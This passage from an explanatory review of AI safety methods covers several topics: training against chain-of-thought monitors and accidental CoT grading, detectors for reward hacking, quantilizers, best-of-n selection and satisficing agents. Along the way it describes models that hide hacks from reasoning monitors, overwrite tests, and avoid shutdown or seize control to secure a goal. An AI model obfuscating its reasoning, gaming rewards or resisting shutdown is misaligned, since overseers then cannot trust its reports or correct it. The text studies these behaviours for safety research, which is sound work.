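This was one small run, and the size of the effect may not carry over to other developers' models. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so they might respond to such a penalty more quickly. Still, Google's policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why.

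### Earlier evidence and other accidents

OpenAI had found a similar problem in 2025 when it trained models against a monitor that read their reasoning. Some models kept misbehaving, but their reasoning no longer showed it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that can't see the reasoning.

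Developers have found this policy hard to follow. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes an error that exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding such mistakes, but OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found that it had made them too.

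Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of training in which language models that graded answers also saw the reasoning behind some of them. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI could not measure any effect on the grades, and its score for how easily a monitor can read the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also retrained another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no change in that score.

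This is consistent with Google's result, because Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, while OpenAI's graders had no such target and may have mostly ignored the reasoning. But Redwood points out that OpenAI's tests could miss a small, specific loss. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts and was penalized only then, it could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the overall score. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed this kind of remark, and concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

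OpenAI also ran experiments in which it rewarded certain features of the reasoning, such as sounding confident. All but one of its experiments on the effects of such grading used more affected samples than the training of any released model, and the reasoning didn't change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for the features OpenAI had tested, but rare remarks about harmful goals might respond to training at a different rate.

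### The cost of ignoring a confession

A developer that keeps the reasoning out of the reward gives up a training signal. Suppose a model hacks in 1,000 training answers. Checks on the answers catch 400 of these hacks, and a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 800. If only the answer checks affect the reward, the developer knowingly rewards at least 400 hacks, and training makes hacks like these more common. Holmstrom's informativeness principle would favour using the reasoning, since it contains information about the model's behaviour that the answer doesn't.

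In Google's run, penalizing the reasoning seems to have achieved little. The suspicious features became more common anyway, and the developer missed a growing share of the hacks. Nobody knows whether hacking would have risen even more without the penalty, but a developer loses little by giving up a signal that mainly changes the model's vocabulary.

A developer can also recover part of the reasoning's value by using it to repair the task. If the reasoning reveals a faulty test, fixing the test removes the reward from every hack that relies on it, whether or not the model mentions the hack. Discarding only the answers whose reasoning mentions a hack would be riskier, because unmentioned hacks would still earn rewards and training would favour them. Redwood similarly warns about selecting against the reward hacking that a developer happens to observe.

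### Penalizing the action instead

The main alternative is to penalize the hack itself. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by changing its actions or its writing, and it may be able to change the writing without losing any reward. If the detector works, a penalty on the action should be harder to avoid without behaving better.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this approach on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained it without written reasoning, so their detectors judged either its answers or its internal activity. In one task, the model could overwrite the tests meant to check its code. In another, it could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In a third, it could score higher on a biography by adding false details.

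Their coding task shows how accurate a detector needs to be. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests. Suppose each program that the detector flags loses 3 points, and the detector makes random mistakes 10% of the time. The average rewards are then:

- for a hack, 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- for an honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time, 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

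Honest work brings more reward than hacking in this case. The two would bring equal reward at an accuracy of 82.5%, and hacking would bring more below that. If the model could solve half the problems, the break-even accuracy would fall to 75%. This fits their results from runs without a detector, where all the runs on the hardest problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest.

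Real detectors did worse than expected from this arithmetic. When Wong and colleagues subtracted points for flagged programs, most runs still ended in reward hacking. Simulated detectors with random errors worked as well as real ones or better, even when they were no more accurate before training. A real detector repeatedly misses the same kinds of hacks, so training rewards the model for using them. A detector's accuracy before training was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would work during training.

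*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes the general argument that training favours a model that treats a safety rule as an obstacle if breaking the rule earns more reward than following it, even after the expected penalty. More training can also make violations harder to detect, so a penalty that was large enough at the start may later be too small.

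Wong and colleagues improved on the simple penalty by using a more capable language model as the judge, flagging more answers even though this raised more false alarms, and adding easier problems. For detectors that read internal activity, they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. With these changes, both kinds of detector brought hacking in the medical task down to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the judge suppressed the hacking, but the detector of internal activity helped only slightly. They concluded that no method in their experiments fully prevented reward hacking without reducing performance.

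These results support using detectors on actions, but they don't settle whether a developer should use the reasoning as well, because the model wrote no reasoning. Penalizing actions may also affect the reasoning indirectly. Drori and colleagues found that training a model to produce safe-looking answers can make its reasoning look safe too, even when the monitor never sees the reasoning. This can happen because the same network writes both, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other. The paper proposes two changes to training that reduce the problem. Baum argues that training can also favour motivated reasoning, in which a model talks itself into the action that earns reward, even if the reward never scores the reasoning directly.

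So penalizing the action is better than penalizing the text, but the text may still become less informative. A developer who penalizes the action needs to check whether the reasoning keeps mentioning the hacks that remain.

### Out of the reward but still available to read

A developer who keeps a model's reasoning out of the reward can still store it, search it and act on it, whereas Prat's evaluator had to avoid seeing the adviser's action at all. OpenAI lists monitoring the reasoning as one of several layers of protection, along with safety training, behavioural tests and reviews of agents' code. The reasoning can also help a developer decide whether to release a model or investigate a training run.

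The information is useful for these decisions because it is kept out of the reward. A measurement is more trustworthy if nobody has optimized against it, as with the private test data in a machine-learning competition. Redwood describes such measurements as properties that developers "intended to be held out" and warns that accidentally optimizing against them can make safety evaluations badly misleading.

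The policy also rules out some rewards that aren't meant to catch misconduct. Process rewards for correctness score the reasoning, as did DeepSeek's bonus for keeping to one language. These rewards don't penalize a model for admitting to a shortcut, but they give it an incentive to write for a grader. A developer has to decide whether better or more readable solutions are worth that risk.

Inspecting a model's reasoning can become a weak form of scoring. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one whose reasoning contains the fewest worrying remarks. That version may be the best behaved, or it may be the one that mentions its misbehaviour least. Because the developer makes only one choice, this puts far less pressure on the reasoning than penalising every training answer would. But the pressure grows if the developer keeps changing the training process until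 the worrying remarks disappear.

The accidents at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI show that announcing the policy isn't enough. Large developers use many training tasks, written by different teams, and any task may pass the reasoning to a grader by mistake. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes contain the error, the sample has a better than 99.9% chance of including at least one affected episode. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. Developers can catch rarer errors by automatically altering only the reasoning in many stored episodes and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that Anthropic could have set up a reasonably reliable process in a couple of person-weeks, which is very little compared with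 the cost of training a leading model.

Even a perfect separation would protect the reasoning only from direct scoring. Redwood thinks other influences, such as training new models on the outputs of older ones, may matter more than the small accidents. Such training can pass on uninformative reasoning. Changes in how models work could also leave developers with less to read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, keeping the written part out of the reward will preserve less of the evidence developers want.

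## Quantilizers and limits on selecting the top-scoring action

A developer can also leave the proxy reward as it is and limit how hard an AI system pursues it. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this with agents called quantilizers. A quantilizer uses the proxy reward to rank the actions that a base policy might take, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. It ignores differences in proxy reward within that fraction.

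MIRI's announcement post *New paper* gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to make money on the stock market. If the goal doesn't account for market crashes, the most profitable plan might cause one. If the base policy is the behaviour of human traders, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the top tenth of what traders would do. Plans that crash the market stay rare in that tenth because traders hardly ever attempt them.

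### The limit on hidden harm

To build a 0.1-quantilizer, start with the action that has the highest proxy reward and work down the ranking until the base probabilities add up to 0.1. Multiply those probabilities by 10 so that they add up to one, and give every other action a probability of zero. (If the last action overshoots the total, keep only the part of its probability that fits.) In general, if the base policy takes action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer's probability Q(a) satisfies

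Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), zero or more, that the proxy misses. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a),

so the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base policy. The proof uses only the probabilities, so heavy-tailed reward error, which can defeat a KL penalty, doesn't weaken the bound.

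Suppose the base policy chooses a disastrous action once in a million times, and that action has the highest proxy reward. A maximizer always chooses it, while a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it once in 100,000 times. Suppose also that the disaster loses 5,000 points and the base policy's proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| q | Average proxy score | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Score minus harm |
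|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the base policy) | 0.50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | −4.0 |

Here the best value of q is 0.1, but a developer would have to know the hidden cost to work that out. Trial runs are little help. At q = 0.01, a thousand runs have only about a 10% chance of including the disaster, so the developer will probably just see a higher score. Demski and Garrabrant call quantilization risky because lowering q seems to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden.

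### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Suppose a developer won't let any action become more than ten times as likely as under the base policy. The developer gets the highest average score within that limit by raising the top-scoring action's probability tenfold, then the next one's, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This strategy is a 0.1-quantilizer. A strategy that makes some action twenty times as likely might score higher, but if all the hidden harm lies in that action, the expected harm also rises twentyfold. Together, these two points give Taylor's optimality result that, for the right q, a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance of any strategy.

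Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that some other ways of mixing imitation with optimization guarantee no limit on how bad the chosen action is. For example, an agent that always takes the action with the highest weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations may choose one that people almost never take.

A KL penalty avoids this by spreading probability over many answers. If rewards lie between 0 and B and the penalty has weight β, the best policy makes no answer more than exp(B/β) times as likely as it was under the original policy. A capped reward with a strong penalty therefore gives a guarantee similar to a quantilizer's. With a cap of 1, a β of about 0.43 limits the increase to tenfold. The main PAR experiment used a β of 0.005, which gives a limit of exp(200), too large to offer any protection.

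The optimality result needs hidden effects that can be very bad but not very good. Carey writes the evaluator's true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden reward, and assumes that the people giving demonstrations lose at most k of hidden reward on average. A teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but then has to show it in the demonstrations. If the hidden reward for an action can be at most c, a quantilizer guarantees

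average proxy reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

The last term matters when good behaviour in some demonstrations makes up for bad behaviour in others. Suppose a delivery firm scores couriers on parcels per hour. Nine couriers in ten wait at the door, which earns 1 point of hidden reward, and the tenth throws parcels over fences, which loses 9. The average hidden reward is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. But the parcel-throwers are the fastest, so a 0.1-quantilizer copies only them and loses 9 points every time, as the formula allows.

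Carey then asked what happens when hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't. With the same evenly spread scores as before, and k = 0.005, the guarantees are:

| Largest possible hidden loss | Imitation | 0.1-quantilizer | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.495 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.495 | −1.05 | −1.00 |

In this setting, either imitating or optimizing always has the best guarantee. Large hidden benefits in the demonstrations that the quantilizer rejects could be offsetting losses in the ones it keeps, so the good average doesn't rule out those losses. The agent does best either to take the top-scoring action and accept the risk of the largest possible loss, or to avoid that risk by imitating. If hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee, because any change in how often the agent takes each action could do unlimited damage.

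Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where the effects missing from the proxy are mostly harmful, but they are a poor fit where people routinely do a lot of good that the proxy doesn't measure.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that an agent could exploit. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley and reach a finish line quickly. In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling. In Video Pinball, the true reward was the game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely, adding to the score.

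| Task | Proxy reward | What the optimizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | Somewhat worse |

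To make quantilizers, Carey ranked recordings of human play by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction. In all three tasks, the quantilizers earned more true reward than standard reinforcement learning programs trained on the proxy reward.

The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is stronger than the results support. One of the baselines was plain imitation of all the recordings, and the quantilizers clearly beat it only in Hopper. The optimizer was easy to beat because Carey had chosen proxies that were easy to exploit. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, imitation beat both the optimizer and the quantilizers.

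The results also don't match the theory. Of the three tasks, the guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because the hidden reward there can never be positive, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. This may be partly because Carey had 3,835 recordings for Hopper but only 380 for Video Pinball, where the top tenth left just 38 games to learn from. In Video Pinball, a smaller q didn't even reliably raise the proxy reward. In Hopper, forward lean correlated with good performance in the human recordings, so the top 1% by lean were better examples to copy.

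### Choosing the best of n answers

A language model can give too many different answers to rank them all. Developers can instead draw n answers to a prompt and use the one the reward model scores highest. This method, called best-of-n sampling, has a bound like a quantilizer's. If the language model gives answer a with probability D(a), the chance that a is among the n drawn is at most n × D(a). Best-of-n can only select an answer that was drawn, so it makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the language model alone.

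For the same worst case, a quantilizer gets a higher average score than picking the best of several answers. On average, the best of ten answers scores higher than 91% of the base policy's answers, while a 0.1-quantilizer's answer scores higher than 95%. A developer can approximate the quantilizer by drawing 100 answers and picking at random from the best ten. This also makes no answer more than ten times as likely as under the base policy, but it takes ten times as much computation as picking the best of ten.

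Both methods use only the order of the scores, so overrating an answer by 1,000 points makes it no more likely to be selected than overrating it by just enough to rank first. Both methods still fail if bad answers rank first too often. This could happen if the top 1% of answers by score are worthless, even if every other answer is as good as its rank.

| Answers drawn | Average rank by proxy score | Average true quality |
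|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

The proxy score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at about ten answers. A 0.1-quantilizer gets 0.85.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that under best-of-n, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. The paper describes reward hacking as inevitable, but its theorem also allows quality to keep improving, to fall from the start, or to fall and then recover. The outcome depends on where the reward model's errors are.

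In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small Llama model generated up to 512 answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and a reward model selected one. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model gave higher scores to long, elaborate answers. Some of the drop may reflect answers in the wrong format, since one example analysed in the paper was both wrong and badly formatted.

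### Softer selection

One remedy is to sometimes pick an answer other than the top-scoring one. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very large λ it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Between these extremes, an answer with a slightly lower score still has a good chance of being picked.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this with 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy score equal the true score except in the top few percent, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. When the top 5% of answers were mis-scored this way, soft selection at the best λ produced about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

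They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores served as the true reward. Some of the small models' scores conflicted with the larger one's throughout, and in those cases the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the small model.

Another of their methods, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. When scores are evenly spread, it comes very close, without any training, to the policy that training with a KL penalty would produce. A developer can try different penalty strengths by changing the average number of answers.

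Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm can find the best setting for any of these methods, but it needs true scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a stronger model that is too expensive to use all the time. The developer needs these scores to stop near the peak, and would otherwise have to guess λ, just as they would have to guess q.

Yu and colleagues still selected the top-scoring answer but corrected the scores first. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so they subtracted the prediction error from the score. When selecting from 512 answers, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1%, which is also above the uncorrected reward model's peak accuracy. In one case, the correction moved a long, wrong answer from near the top of 1,000 answers to 996th place.

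This method adds information about which scores to trust, whereas a quantilizer treats everything in the top fraction alike. Yu and colleagues argue that methods limiting the whole distribution of answers are too cautious, because they suppress unusual answers that are actually better along with those that exploit the reward model. On BIG-Bench Hard, though, discarding the reward model worked best. Selecting from 512 answers by typicality alone got 22.1% right, compared with 11.0% when selecting by the corrected score.

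### A robot with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied best-of-n to a simulated robot arm. A model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a checking program simulated each one and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers added errors to the checker but not to the world where the robot acted. One error made the checker misjudge the positions of objects by about 10 centimetres, and the other two made the arm respond too weakly or too strongly in the checker's simulations.

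| Selection, over all 60 task cases | Finished safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, faulty checker | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect checker | 49.8% | 4.5% |

So even a faulty checker helped on average, though it gave only about half the gain in safe completion and little of the gain in safety. The reversals appeared in particular tasks. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, and rule-breaking rose from 10% to 18%. The rate for handing over a can of soda fell from 50% to 10% between 5 and 75 candidates. Khattar and colleagues picked these cases because they showed the effect strongly, and each soda figure comes from ten attempts.

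Allowing only movements that the checker predicted to be safe didn't solve the problem. When the checker misjudged positions, the number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A larger pool contains more dangerous movements that wrongly appear safe.

Soft selection recovered about 4 percentage points of safe completion for each of the two errors in the arm's response, reaching 53.0% and 52.2%, but only about 1 point when the checker misjudged positions. Each figure comes from 600 attempts and has a standard error of about 2 points. Each is also the best of several settings, so part of the gain may be luck, and no single setting was best for every error. Oddly, soft selection with a faulty checker did better than strict selection with a perfect one. If that difference is real, soft selection must also be correcting for something else, perhaps the fact that the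 checker looks only five steps ahead.

### An unsafe base policy

The quantilizer's bound is relative to the base policy. If a model cheats on coding tests 5% of the time and cheating always scores highest, a 0.1-quantilizer built on that model cheats half the time. At q = 0.05 it always cheats. The bound therefore gives little protection unless the base policy rarely takes the harmful action.

Human behaviour is the obvious candidate for a quantilizer's base distribution, but it is hard to turn into a suitable one. If a very accurate model predicts that a person will almost certainly take one particular action, the top tenth of the distribution is that same action, and the quantilizer can't improve on it. A less accurate model gives the quantilizer more actions to choose from, but some of them are the model's mistakes, including actions that no person would take.

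MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid handing its task to a maximizer, because doing so would be bizarre under the base policy. That depends on whose behaviour the base policy copies. Programmers write and run optimization software every day, so a quantilizer based on their work could easily do the same.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is false in a few situations, such as a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. The paper's quantilizer picks a situation at random from those with a high observed reward and stays in it. If at most 0.1% of situations give a false reward and truly good ones are common, this agent loses at most about 6% of the achievable reward, while a maximizer could lose nearly all of it.

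Choosing actions at random protects against a bad situation only if most actions don't lead to it. Suppose one action leads to a good situation and 99 lead to the same false one. An agent that sometimes tries a random action will end up in the false situation on 99% of those tries, while an agent that picks at random between the two situations will end up there half the time.

### Repeated decisions

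Suppose a disaster takes six steps in a row, and the base policy takes each step one time in ten, so it completes the sequence one time in a million. If each step is also in the top tenth by proxy reward, an agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately at each step takes all six every time. The quantilizer can make each choice at most ten times as likely as under the base policy, but six choices together can become a million times as likely. Khattar and colleagues' robot chose a new movement every five steps and could make 40 choices in one attempt, so a limit on each choice does little to limit the attempt as a whole.

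The agent can instead quantilize once, over complete plans, and keep the tenfold limit for the whole task. This loses most of the benefit when the task has many separate parts. Suppose a plan consists of 100 independent jobs, each with a score spread evenly from 0 to 1. High and low scores largely cancel out within each plan, so the top tenth of plans average only about 0.55 per job. Quantilizing each job separately would give an average of 0.95.

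If the agent chooses separately for each job and the harm in one job doesn't depend on the others, the total expected harm still rises at most tenfold. When harm depends only on the situation the agent is in, the developer can instead limit how much more time the agent spends in each situation than the base policy would, and a computer can efficiently find the best policy under that limit. Neither method protects against a disaster that builds up from steps that are harmless by themselves.

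Everitt and colleagues also found that many different plans can collect their reward from the same false source, so picking at random among high-scoring plans may only change how the agent reaches that source. They designed an agent that chooses among plans with different sources of reward, but it has to evaluate every possible policy first, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

### Power-seeking

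An agent can reach many goals more easily if it stays switched on and keeps its options open. Turner (2022) proved in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, in a range of settings, most reward functions have an optimal policy that does this. Turner also extended the result from perfect optimizers to many "retargetable" decision procedures, roughly those that a developer can point at different goals. A quantilizer fits this description because changing its proxy reward changes which actions reach the top fraction.

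Picking at random from the top outcomes doesn't remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can reach ten outcomes. Nine require it to stay on, and the tenth is being shut down. If every ranking of the outcomes is equally common among goals, a maximizer avoids shutdown for 90% of goals. A quantilizer that picks from the top two, with all ten equally likely under the base policy, always avoids shutdown for 80% of goals and avoids it half the time for the other 20%.

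The example depends on a base policy that treats all outcomes alike. If the base policy accepts shutdown 99.9% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer resists shutdown at most 1% of the time, whatever its goal. Turner's result and Taylor's bound are therefore compatible. The power-seeking objection is strong when a quantilizer chooses from everything it could do, but much weaker when it chooses from what cooperative people would do.

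### The cost in performance

In 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered limiting optimization as a safety measure. They expected it to reduce performance significantly and didn't think the safety benefit would justify it. This was mostly a prediction since, as they acknowledged, most proposals for making AI systems safer by design hadn't been tested in leading systems, with MONA as the notable exception.

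The best-of-n experiments are evidence against the objection where the score is unreliable. On GSM8K, stopping at the peak would have given better answers than using all 512 samples, with less computation. The objection is much stronger where the score is reliable. If a model solves a hard maths problem once in 1,000 tries, a 0.1-quantilizer can solve it at most 1% of the time, even with a perfect answer checker, while reinforcement learning has no such limit.

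The same limit applies to both rare successes and rare disasters. If good plans make up one in 1,000 of the base policy's plans and disastrous ones one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could find a good plan nearly every time with at most a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. If good plans are one in a billion, any q small enough to find them reliably would also let the agent choose a disastrous one every time. Quantilizers can help find good plans that people already come up with fairly often, but they offer no protection in a search for plans that people would almost never think of.

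Two theoretical papers still argue for some limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its model, that a capable enough agent maximizing a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the developer specifies the proxy in astronomical detail. An agent with a suitable proxy can do better than the status quo if its abilities are sufficiently restricted, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful, so developers should stop early to leave a safety margin.

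This is too pessimistic for ordinary losses of quality, because Khalaf and colleagues can locate the peak from a sample of true scores, but it is probably right for rare disasters. A sample of 10,000 answers has only a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million disaster, so a developer who tunes the limit on that sample will almost certainly set it as if the disaster didn't exist.

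## Agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum

A quantilizer picks at random among high-scoring actions. An agent could instead settle for any action that reaches a set target. The economist Herbert Simon described similar behavior in people in papers from 1955 and 1956. He argued that people rarely look for the best option. Instead, they set an aspiration level and accept the first option that reaches it, which he called satisficing.

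Simon's explanation for satisficing was that search is limited. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2025) lists three constraints: people don't know all the options and outcomes, they can't process complex information perfectly, and they have little time or computing power. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of someone who stops looking for an apartment once they find one that is good enough.

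Shinriki and colleagues study a learning rule for an agent that chooses repeatedly among options such as slot machines. The agent values each machine at

share of past choices × (average payout − target)

and plays the one with the highest value. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) applies the same idea to choices that depend on context.

Suppose one machine pays out 60% of the time and another 40%. With a target of 50%, only the first machine is good enough, so satisficing and maximizing lead to the same choice. With a target of 30%, the agent may stay with the worse machine because it tried that one first. With a target of 90%, neither machine is good enough, so the agent never settles on one and, by the formula, plays the worse machine about three eighths of the time. In simulations, Shinriki and colleagues reduced the losses from unreachable targets by adjusting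 the target to the evidence.

The safety argument for satisficing is that very high scores may come from extreme or harmful actions, so an agent that doesn't need such scores may be less dangerous. But Simon's rule accepts any plan that reaches the target, so it doesn't guarantee moderation. If search takes little compute, an agent asked for 100 units may find a plan that makes a million as easily as one that makes 100.

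### Capped utility and the pursuit of certainty

One way to program an agent to aim for only 100 units is to cap its utility at that amount. Suppose it scores 1 for delivering at least 100 units and 0 otherwise. Ordinary production succeeds 99% of the time. If the agent also seizes control of the power supply so that nobody can interrupt the work, it succeeds 99.99% of the time. The agent therefore seizes control, because doing so raises its expected score from 0.99 to 0.9999.

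Capping the score at 100 units removes any reason to make a 101st, but the agent can still raise its expected score by protecting the first 100. Each further precaution might cut the chance of failure by a factor of ten. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so an agent that compares only expected scores will keep adding precautions. Unlike a language model trained with a KL penalty, such an agent isn't penalized for departing from a base policy.

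Penalizing the agent for effort helps. With a penalty of 0.0005 for each tenfold cut in the failure rate, it would stop after two cuts, because a third would gain only 0.00009. But the penalty covers only the drawbacks the designer thought of. A precaution that incurs little penalty but greatly harms other people would still be worthwhile to the agent.

### Armstrong's argument

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer that is content once its expected utility reaches a target. If the target is nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure it has made ten. An agent with capped utility might keep counting them to become more certain.

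A commenter on the post pointed out a different flaw in this definition with a more extreme example. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips averages 10, so the satisficer would accept it, although it would almost certainly end up with nothing. An agent with its utility capped at 9 would value the same gamble at 0.000009 and reject it.

Armstrong's main concern was that a satisficer might rewrite itself as a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so becoming one gives the satisficer at least as much expected utility as staying a satisficer, unless others punish maximizers. If the satisficer needs a complicated plan to reach its target, rewriting itself and leaving the plan to the maximizer may be easier. Armstrong concluded that, without very good rules against such rewriting, designers should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous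 as maximizers.

Another commenter gave an example in which the satisficer has to change. An agent with a target of 9 paperclips enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it refuses, it gets 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects 8.5, which is below its target. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and so expects 9 before the toss, which means the agent can reach its target by becoming a maximizer. It could also decide in advance to refuse the 9, but then it would be acting as a maximizer.

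The title of Armstrong's post is a little too strong. A satisficer that can already reach its target has no reason either to become a maximizer or to avoid becoming one. Stopping the agent from changing its own code would not be enough, because it could build a separate maximizer to do the work.

### An exact target on average

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents with a different kind of target. For example, a system that manages the climate might have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, which the project published in 2024, argues that it may be impossible to write down any objective that is safe to maximize.

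In the simplest design, the agent must make its expected total equal the target, so it fails if that total is too high as well as if it is too low. This rules out some behaviour that satisficing allows. For example, an agent that needs at least 2.5 apples on average can bring home as many as possible, but it isn't allowed to do that if it needs exactly 2.5.

An agent can meet its target on average and still be unsafe. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* points out that an agent could do this by tossing a weighted coin to decide whether to maximize or minimize. If its task were to restore the pre-industrial temperature, it might cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's algorithm looks for more moderate actions by setting a new target at each step.

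In the project's example, an AI butler is choosing how to get apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that gets there in time two times out of three, or stay at home. At the market it buys either 3 apples or 6. The butler first works backwards to find the lowest and highest average number of apples that each choice allows.

| First choice | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
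| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

With a target of 2.5 apples, it then proceeds as follows:

1. It gives each action its own target, as close to 2.5 as the action's range allows. Walking gets 3, the bus 2.5 and staying at home 0.
2. It picks one action with a target of 2.5 or less and one with a target of 2.5 or more. These can be the same action.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make their targets average 2.5.
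4. When it sees the result, it moves its target to the same relative position in the new range.

Suppose the agent takes the bus. Its target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If it reaches the market, where the range is 3 to 6, its new target is a quarter of the way along that range, or 3.75. It therefore buys 6 apples with a probability of 1/4 and otherwise buys 3. If the bus is late, the agent gets no apples. On average, it gets 2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5 apples.

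It could also choose between walking and staying at home, in which case it would walk with probability 5/6 and buy 3 apples. The table compares both methods with the weighted coin.

| Method | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or stay at home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Take the bus | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Maximize or minimize | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 |

All three average 2.5 apples, but the first gives the steadiest results. The algorithm works over any number of steps because an action's range is the weighted average of the ranges that could follow it. Keeping the same relative position in each of those ranges therefore preserves the average.

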